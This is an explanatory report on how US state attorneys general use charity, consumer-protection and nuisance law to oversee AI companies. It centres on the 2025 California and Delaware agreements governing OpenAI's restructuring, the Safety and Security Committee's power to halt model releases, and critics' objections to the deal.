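# State attorneys general as overseers of frontier AI companies

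## What state attorneys general can do to an AI company

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who advises its agencies and legislature, represents it in court, and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Since 2024, several attorneys general have used these powers against companies that build artificial intelligence, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They rely mostly on laws far older than the technology, which cover charities, deceptive business practices and public nuisances. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much these laws can improve safety without new legislation.

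### The office

All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories have an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. In Maine the legislature chooses by secret ballot, and in Tennessee the state supreme court chooses. Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* (2020) counts 45 state constitutions that establish the office; the other five states created it by statute.

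According to MultiState's guide to the office, an elected attorney general answers to the voters and can pursue an independent agenda, while an appointed one depends more on whoever made the appointment. A company may therefore face an attorney general whom the governor does not control, and a different one with different priorities after the next election. An attorney general always represents the state and its residents as a whole, so a family that blames a chatbot for a death needs its own lawyer.

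A state attorney general usually starts from an existing law, often worded very generally, and has to persuade a judge that a particular company has broken it or is about to. A regulator such as the federal Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can write detailed rules in advance and keep a product off the market until it approves it. Some states do let their attorneys general issue consumer protection rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, proposed this in 1970, according to *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). But no attorney general has general authority to decide how AI companies must test their models.

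### Charitable-trust authority

Charitable-trust authority has mattered most with OpenAI. It lets an attorney general supervise charities and make them use their assets for their stated purpose. The power comes from medieval England. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who will notice if the trustee misuses the money and can sue, but a trust for the relief of the poor or the advancement of science has no such beneficiaries. Common law courts therefore let the attorney general represent the public as the ultimate beneficiary, according to the ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, whose judges and scholars restate US law. The same authority now covers charities of every legal form, including nonprofit corporations.

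Donors and members of the public mostly cannot sue. Sugin, a scholar of nonprofit law, observes that directors have standing (the right to bring a case) over breaches of duty, but beneficiaries and donors generally do not. For the charities covered by California's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the plaintiff can be the corporation itself, an officer, a director, someone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, the attorney general, or a person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue. Directors do use this right. According to Justia's summary of *Turner v. Victoria*, the California Supreme Court let a director continue her suit after she lost her board seat. But when a whole board agrees on a plan, the attorney general is often the only one both willing and entitled to challenge it.

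Press reports, whistleblowers and former directors can all prompt an attorney general to use this power, according to *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder 2018), a chapter by two assistant attorneys general in NAAG's handbook. Many states also require a charity to notify the attorney general before it merges, dissolves or sells significant assets, so that the office learns of the transaction in time to stop it. In court, the attorney general must show that the directors breached a duty: the duty of care (to make informed decisions), of loyalty (to put the charity ahead of their own interests) or of obedience (to follow the law and the charity's mission). A bad decision is not a breach if the directors acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed that they were serving the charity's interests.

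If the attorney general proves a breach, a judge can halt acts outside the charity's purpose, remove directors, appoint a receiver, order restitution or dissolve the corporation. The sums can be very large. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* cites the case as a precedent for OpenAI.

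California's version of the power is strong. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and lets the office recover its legal and expert costs from defendants. Under *section 12591*, no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. But Carlson and Calder quote the classic formula that a duty to supervise charities includes no right to regulate them or direct their daily affairs. An attorney general can therefore insist that a charity pursue its mission but has much less say over how it does so. This limit matters a good deal for AI safety, because whether a given model is safe enough to release looks, on its face, like the kind of judgment the law leaves to directors.

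OpenAI falls under this authority because a nonprofit controls its for-profit business. It began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit based in California, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, benefits all of humanity. Four years later it added a for-profit arm to attract investors. In October 2025 a restructuring known as the recapitalization turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. (California's statutes use "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit.) The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general has authority because the nonprofit is chartered there, and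 California's because it operates and keeps charitable assets there. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

### Consumer protection statutes

Most AI companies are not charities, and the most common tool against them is the consumer protection statute, a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has one, and many follow a model act that the FTC first published in 1967. The CFPB reports that 36 states had passed laws based on it by 1971. These statutes can apply to products they don't mention, so a company that misleadingly advertises a chatbot as safe for children could violate them. They are harder to apply when a company has said nothing to customers about a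 danger, or when the people at risk never bought anything.

State consumer protection laws also vary in strength. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) called Delaware's prohibitions relatively weak because the statute broadly banned deceptive acts but not unfair ones. The center found that in most states the attorney general did not have to prove that a business acted knowingly or intentionally; the main exceptions were Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming. Courts in every state could order a business to stop the practice and return customers' money, and in every state but Rhode Island they could also impose civil penalties for a first violation. The maximum penalty ranged from $1,000 per violation in states such as Pennsylvania to $50,000 in Illinois, where the higher amount required the state to show intent to defraud.

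Because penalties are charged per violation, even a small penalty can add up to a large sum for a chatbot company with millions of users. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and after a trial without a jury, the California Superior Court found that the state had proved its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. The state had to show only that the marketing was likely to deceive reasonable doctors and patients. The judge set the penalty at just $1,250 per violation but counted 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of another, according to the account of the appeal in Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, for a total of nearly $344 million. The appeals court cut the total to $302 million and upheld the rest, the Associated Press (2022) reported.

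State law often lets an attorney general pursue company officers personally. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state wants civil penalties and an order barring the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Public nuisance

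A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. A court can order the defendant to stop and remedy it. Early cases concerned blocked highways and gunpowder stored in cities. *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (Kendrick, 2023) describes the doctrine as central to more than 3,000 modern lawsuits over opioid painkillers. Public nuisance appeals to attorneys general because a claim doesn't require a contract, sale or misleading statement. Anything that seriously endangers public health or safety may qualify, so a claim could in principle cover harm to people who never used the product.

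In a public nuisance suit, the plaintiff must show a substantial and unreasonable interference, according to *What is Public Nuisance?*, an explainer from the Institute for Legal Reform, the US Chamber of Commerce's legal arm, which opposes expanding such suits. The interference must affect a right the public holds in common, and the plaintiff must connect it to the defendant's conduct. The main remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance, which in the opioid cases has come to include paying to repair the damage. The institute's *Taming the Litigation Monster* (2022) points out that early American courts gave that remedy only to governments and left private people to seek damages for injuries specific to them.

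Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In August 2022, San Francisco won at trial against the pharmacy chain Walgreens. A federal judge found that the way Walgreens filled opioid prescriptions had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, a case that Workman (2024) examines in detail. But the supreme courts of New Jersey and Rhode Island rejected nuisance claims against makers of lead paint, decisions that the defense law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon cites with approval. Merrill, in a reply to Kendrick, criticizes the modern definition of public nuisance as "extraordinarily broad".

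The nearest precedent for a public nuisance claim against an AI company comes from social media. School districts argued that the platforms' effects on students were a public nuisance under the laws of 19 states. In November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claims on the substance of nuisance law under the laws of only four states: Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina. The court decided only whether the claims could go ahead, not whether the companies were liable. Florida has since included a nuisance claim in its ten-count suit against OpenAI, which the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* summarizes.

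### Subpoenas and multistate actions

An attorney general can use an investigative subpoena, which many states call a civil investigative demand, to obtain documents or testimony before filing suit. The office needs to suspect a violation but doesn't yet have to prove one. A company that refuses can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand, and the judge can order it to comply. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2025), the text of a Harvard law course, points out that most civil litigants must file a case before they can ask for evidence. From an AI company, the office might demand internal test results or emails about a launch date, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. The power also has critics, and the course includes a 2024 *Texas Tribune* article about the Texas attorney general's use of consumer law against political targets.

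Attorneys general also work together through multistate actions, which are investigations, letters or sets of lawsuits that several of them run jointly, usually because a company has done the same thing to residents of many states. Each state still has to prove its case under its own law, and each can settle or drop out on its own. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) helps them coordinate. Reporters often write as if NAAG itself were acting. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*, by former assistant attorneys general now in private practice, calls this a misnomer. NAAG is never a party to a lawsuit or settlement, and it endorses legislation only with the approval of a bipartisan group of at least 36 members. A joint letter has no legal force, so its influence depends on how many offices could follow it with subpoenas.

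### From letter to settlement

Most cases begin with a quiet inquiry. On 6 December 2024, for example, a California deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI about its reported plan to become a for-profit company. He cited the clause in its articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicates its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked how OpenAI meant to transfer those assets and what they were worth, and requested an answer by 8 January. If the response to such a letter is poor or worrying, the attorney general usually issues a subpoena. The two sides then negotiate, and the attorney general either settles or sues.

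Companies often settle before judgment. Penalties charged per violation are hard to predict, and a trial makes internal documents public. Losing can also invite more suits. Under the FTC's 1970 model act, a judgment won by an attorney general served as initial proof of wrongdoing in private cases and class actions. A company with a pending transaction has another reason to settle, because even a weak lawsuit can delay the deal for years. OpenAI was in that position in 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the transaction. A year later, OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in return for her Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (the California memorandum).

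Attorneys general have reasons to settle too. Their staffs are small compared with the companies' legal teams, and they can lose in court. They can also bargain for things a judge might never order, such as a seat for a safety official at board meetings, because a company is free to promise more than the law requires. But a settlement leaves no court ruling on whether the law required any of those terms, and the next company can refuse them.

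There are four views on how much all this can do for AI safety. Supporters of the 2025 agreements (the California memorandum and the Delaware statement), including the Delaware Department of Justice, hold that the attorneys general used charity law to get real safety commitments from OpenAI. Critics of the agreements think those commitments are too weak to restrain the company when safety and profit conflict. Advocates of new statutes argue that only legislation can impose safety duties on every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters of national rules want the federal government to set one standard and the states to stand back.

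## The case that charity law won real safety commitments from OpenAI

Supporters of the 2025 agreements compare them with OpenAI's December 2024 plan to take its business out of the nonprofit's control altogether. Ten months later the nonprofit still appointed the directors of the business, a committee of its board could halt the release of a model, and the directors had to leave shareholders' interests out of any decision about safety. Two attorneys general obtained these terms while negotiating over a charity's assets, without relying on a statute about AI.

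Bonta said that his office had won "concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that safety "will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings said in the Delaware Department of Justice announcement that OpenAI had "committed to a governance structure going forward that requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI agreed that the two offices had changed its plans. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), "We made several changes as a result of those discussions," and added that the company was better for them.

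Delaware politicians also praised the deal. Senator Chris Coons welcomed it for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Governor Matt Meyer was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home" (Delaware Governor's Office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). Officials who want to keep a large employer or a famous company's charter in their state have their own reasons to praise such a deal, so their approval is weak evidence about safety. The text of the agreements and the history of the negotiation are better evidence.

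### The legal hook

California's authority comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI cites the act at the start. Sections 12582.1 and 12588 extend the attorney general's supervision to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which Bonta needed because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI (2017) had already registered with the state on a form that refers to the same act.

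Delaware's attorney general acts for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Paragraph 5 of the California memorandum restates the duties that OpenAI's directors owe those beneficiaries under Delaware law, so both offices enforce much the same obligations.

Neither office had to prove that AI is dangerous, because OpenAI's own mission, as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it, covers the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An attorney general who supervises a food bank checks that donations buy food. Making OpenAI's charity pursue its purpose partly means making it pursue safety, which is why supporters think an old body of law can address this new risk.

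### From the December plan to nonprofit control

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. She disclosed the investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief, according to *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (Mealey's). Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would put its start in the spring of 2024.

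On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its plan for the for-profit arm to become a PBC and run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The board said that the company now needed funding on a scale at which investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests.

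Under this plan the nonprofit would still have answered to the attorneys general, but it would no longer have supervised the business. Only shareholders could have acted if the PBC had grossly disregarded its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and three members of advocacy groups.

Few other people could have stopped the plan in court. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was suing to block it, but his right to do so was in dispute. By mid-April 2025, Bonta's office had refused to let him sue on the public's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

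OpenAI's lawyers wrote that response to a petition of 9 April 2025 from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The petitioners argued that OpenAI held all its assets in a charitable trust and had failed to protect them. They wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and distribute them to charities fully independent of the company. A week later, opponents of the plan wrote to both attorneys general in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They pointed out that Altman and senior employees had signed a statement calling it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

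The petitioners compared OpenAI with the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The two foundations created in the Blue Cross of California case could spend their money on health, but they didn't run the insurer. The petitioners asked for a similar separation of OpenAI's charity from its business.

OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison, arguing that no conversion was taking place because the nonprofit would keep control. They added that the actions cited in the petition had relied on section 5914 of the Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that operate or control health facilities. The second objection has some force, since California had a specific rule for health charities but no equivalent for AI developers, so Bonta had to rely on general charity law.

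The lawyers also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. They argued that these assets were mainly the nonprofit's ownership interests in the for-profit arm. The nonprofit had received a stake in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a price based on an independent valuation. The lawyers declined to argue about the scope of Bonta's authority or about the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a corporation's home state governs its internal management. They wrote that there was no point in doing so while the two sides were cooperating. The parties settled before any court ruled on these arguments, so it is unclear what a judge would have ordered.

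OpenAI had given way on its main point ten days before this reply, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two offices. The reply added that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission.

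But the May plan contained no special rule for safety. OpenAI's lawyers described only the usual balancing duty of PBC directors, which would still have let a director trade some safety for profit. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain called the new plan a possible step in the right direction, but assessed it under Delaware's default rules because OpenAI had not publicly committed to anything stricter.

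The safety terms emerged over the next five months. On 5 September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about their "serious concerns" with ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers. They had met the company's legal team in Wilmington earlier that week, according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). In the letter they also relied on charity law, writing that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*.

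OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings announced her statement the next day.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation |
| What directors consider on safety | The mission, balanced against other interests | The same balance | The mission only |
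| Nonprofit's power to halt a release | None | Not specified | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | "Significant", with no figure | About $130 billion, or 26% |
| Advance notice to attorneys general | None promised | None promised | Yes, for major changes in control |

The attorneys general may deserve only part of the credit for the return to nonprofit control. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. *Not For Private Gain* pointed out that these rights would have helped resist a hostile bid. The company therefore had its own reason to give the nonprofit more power. But pressure from the two offices is the most likely explanation for the safety terms, because a rule against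 considering profits does not help keep out a bidder, and OpenAI had not offered such a rule in May.

OpenAI had also told Bonta that a delay would be costly. It said many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. Obsolete reported that SoftBank alone still had $22.5 billion to pay in.

Several opponents of the restructuring concede that the negotiation achieved something. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan and singled out the mission-only rule and the committee's power over releases. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected fiercely to the price the nonprofit received but thought the control terms had "real teeth". These concessions are more persuasive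 than the politicians' praise because they come from people who wanted the attorneys general to refuse. The same critics note that the nonprofit had more control before 2025. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its remaining control "is illusory".

### The California memorandum

The memorandum has 28 paragraphs. The first 21 mostly set out what OpenAI will do, in paragraph 22 Bonta agrees not to object, and the rest deal with disputes and other legal formalities.

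**Control (paragraphs 2 and 7).** The OpenAI Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock. These shares let the Foundation's board appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and nobody else can appoint them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

Paragraph 7 makes it hard for the PBC to get around this. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock with a vote on directors, or to amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of the Class N stock.

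Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. This would be difficult because the Foundation holds 26% of the shares. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it.

Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The same rule covers members of the Safety and Security Committee. It is also in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under company law as well. This gives a director who votes to delay a profitable model on safety grounds a good legal defense if shareholders object.

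The rule could also make an attorney general's case easier to prove. Charity law leaves most decisions to directors, and a judge will be reluctant to decide whether a model was safe enough. But courts are used to deciding whether directors acted for an improper reason. If board minutes showed that the directors had approved a risky release to meet a revenue target, the attorney general could argue that they broke the rule and would not first have to win a technical argument about the model.

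The duty has limits. A director could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead, which is an argument about the mission even if it also favors profits. The company's charter also does not define "safety and security decisions" (commentary in Fortune, 2026).

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, under powers the nonprofit's board gave it in September 2024. Because the PBC is a separate company, paragraph 9 requires a contract between the PBC and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general this contract and any material amendment.

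Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives everything the PBC regularly sends its directors, plus any other safety information they receive.

Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Supporters can fairly call the power to halt a release a veto on paper, although Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote almost a year later that the committee "supposedly" has it.

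**Teenagers (paragraph 12).** OpenAI agrees to keep taking steps to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Bonta had said that his "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Yet this promise is one of the vaguest in the document, with no particular safeguard, deadline or measure of success. It would help an attorney general much more if the company abandoned its protections entirely than if they were merely poor.

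**Meetings, notice and costs (paragraphs 18 to 20).** Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. OpenAI must work with the office on the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The office can therefore question OpenAI regularly without opening a new investigation.

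The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to its mission, a material reduction in Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general cannot veto these changes, but 21 days is long enough for the office to ask a court to stop one. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The office can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense, which could provide expertise the office lacks.

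Paragraphs 22 to 28 of the memorandum cover enforcement. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him complete information. The San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes, and OpenAI accepts its jurisdiction. The memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it, so Bonta's successor will inherit it. It sets no penalty for a breach, which leaves the remedy to the court. In paragraph 28 the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none", and paragraph 23 preserves each side's rights in other litigation. Bonta didn't give up consumer protection or nuisance claims in exchange for the safety terms.

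The remaining paragraphs add ordinary corporate safeguards. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, and within a year at least one Foundation director besides Kolter must serve only on the Foundation's board. The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties.

### Where the Delaware statement differs

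The Delaware statement contains nearly the same commitments as the California memorandum. Not For Private Gain matches most of the statement's paragraphs to paragraphs in the memorandum, and the wording of the mission-only rule is almost identical. The two documents differ mainly in form. California's is an agreement signed by both sides, while Delaware's is a declaration that the attorney general does not object, subject to conditions.

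California also bargained for benefits to its own economy. The memorandum begins with a promise to keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the PBC in the state, and its introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars in annual economic benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice lists no such promise among its conditions. Jennings focused more on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, in both money and access to OpenAI's technology.

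Jennings's office also cared about the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company wrote before it had any commercial products. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Both agreements require the PBC to use the charter's principles. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions" in an interview quoted by Not For Private Gain. The group adds that OpenAI did not put the promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and thinks the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally.

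Delaware can go to court as well. "We are not shy to go into the courtroom," Jennings said two days after the deal.

### How the agreements would apply to a risky model

Suppose OpenAI trains a new model, and its testers find that it gives a novice useful help making a dangerous virus. The PBC's managers can stop work at once, as managers at any company could. The Safety and Security Committee can also step in, because its authority covers development as well as release. But the California memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the attorney general about the test result. The office might hear of it at the next quarterly meeting, if the subject is on the agenda or someone asks.

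Suppose the company then adds safeguards and concludes that the remaining risk falls below its threshold for release. The committee can still demand stronger safeguards or block the release. If the PBC's board discusses the launch, Kolter can attend and read the same safety documents as the directors. The directors are not allowed to weigh expected revenue against the danger. The attorney general again receives no notice, whether the committee blocks the model or approves it.

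If the PBC's managers insist on launching over the committee's objection, the Foundation can enforce its contract with the PBC. Its board can also use the Class N stock to replace the PBC's directors, without telling the attorney general first. An attorney general who learned of the dispute could also go to court, since the memorandum promises that the committee will have this authority. The office would probably learn of it only if someone at the company reported it or if the office asked the right question at a meeting.

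The attorney general would hear earlier if OpenAI tried to change the committee itself. If the Foundation's board wanted to limit the committee to giving advice, it would have to notify the office in advance, although paragraph 11 does not specify how many days. If the board wanted to weaken the Class N stock instead, the 21-day rule would apply. The attorney general could then hire experts, demand more information and ask a judge to intervene before the change took effect.

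If the committee approves the model, the attorney general may learn of the release when the public does. The office could then subpoena the committee's records and the PBC's board minutes, but the model would already be in use. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They would have a strong case if the records showed directors discussing sales targets, but charity law would probably protect directors who had honestly but mistakenly judged the safeguards good enough.

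## The case that the OpenAI agreements are too weak

Most critics of the 2025 agreements think that comparing them with OpenAI's December 2024 plan sets too low a bar. Until October 2025 a nonprofit had full authority over the business, at least on paper, and had to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's assessments, called the deal "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview held a week after the deal closed.

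The critics want different remedies. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, Robert Weissman urged the two attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources to new charities. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, also wants an independent charity to hold the assets, as happened with the state's health insurers in the 1990s. Not For Private Gain instead calls for stronger nonprofit control of the company.

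Separation has a drawback for safety, because an independent charity with $130 billion could fund a great deal of research but could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Weissman replies that the nonprofit never used its control anyway. He saw no sign that it did so after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon had to take him back.

### Not For Private Gain's comparison

In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain compared eight features of the outcome with OpenAI's first plan and with its structure since 2019.

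| | 2019–2025 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Management of the whole business | None | Safety approvals, and power to appoint and remove directors |
| Attorney general oversight | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
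| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with and assist a safer project | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health, and technical work on AI resilience |

Besides the safety terms, the group thinks the agreements may improve supervision. The attorneys general always had the power to supervise the nonprofit, but they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

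The largest loss concerns control of AGI. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it, so the board could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Microsoft now keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI arrives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain concedes that the old promise would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

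The Safety and Security Committee could still block an AGI system that might cause a catastrophe. It is less clear that the committee could block one for concentrating wealth or power in too few hands, since a director could deny that this is a safety issue. The mission-only rule also leaves out decisions such as lobbying. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked for an enforceable duty to put the mission first in everything, but the attorneys general obtained that duty for only one class of decisions.

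### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the deal closed, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, said, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." The Foundation's strongest power is to remove the PBC's directors, but in using it the Foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves.

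The overlap extends to the Safety and Security Committee. Its four members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, so three of the four people checking the PBC also helped run it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps only the committee's chair off the PBC's board.

The best reply, which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave in Obsolete, is that the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission whichever other board they sit on, and that the attorneys general can enforce it. The mission-only rule strengthens this argument because a director voting on a dangerous model has the same legal duty on both boards, so there is no formal conflict.

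The conflict remains wherever the rule does not apply. If the Foundation negotiates with the PBC over money, or considers suing it for breaking their contract, nearly the same people decide for both sides. Even on safety, a director who has spent years building the company may find reasons to think a release serves the mission.

The promise of an independent majority on the PBC's board does little to solve this, because the board decides which of its members are independent. *Obsolete* cited research by two watchdog groups into possible conflicts of interest involving D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Altman cannot count as independent because he is an employee. Without those four, only four of the eight PBC directors would have qualified, one short of a majority. Under the memorandum, the PBC's chief compliance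 officer and outside lawyers also train directors in their duties to the charity.

A foundation can control a company without sharing its board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls pharmaceutical companies but has a fully independent board. The attorneys general settled for one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, to be added within a year. By October 2026, two of the eleven directors fit that description, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This objection still stands, and the attorneys general could have met much of it by requiring most of the committee's members to stay off the PBC's board.

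### A part-time committee and a large company

Whitmer said that relying on "four volunteer corporate directors" without staff would be "a big failure mode". OpenAI has thousands of employees, and judging whether a new model is safe can take detailed technical work. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee also needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law and business professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for it. He said that whether the role would be meaningful depended on who the committee's members were, how active they were and what ties they had to OpenAI.

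Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum partly addresses this concern. It requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to get a team of engineers to test a model before its release.

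But nobody has to use the clause. The memorandum sets no minimum staff or budget for the committee, and the Foundation's board, which includes many PBC directors, would have to make the request. Any employees the PBC lent would be judging their own employer's work. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee has a right to receive help, so the remaining objection is only that nobody is required to get it.

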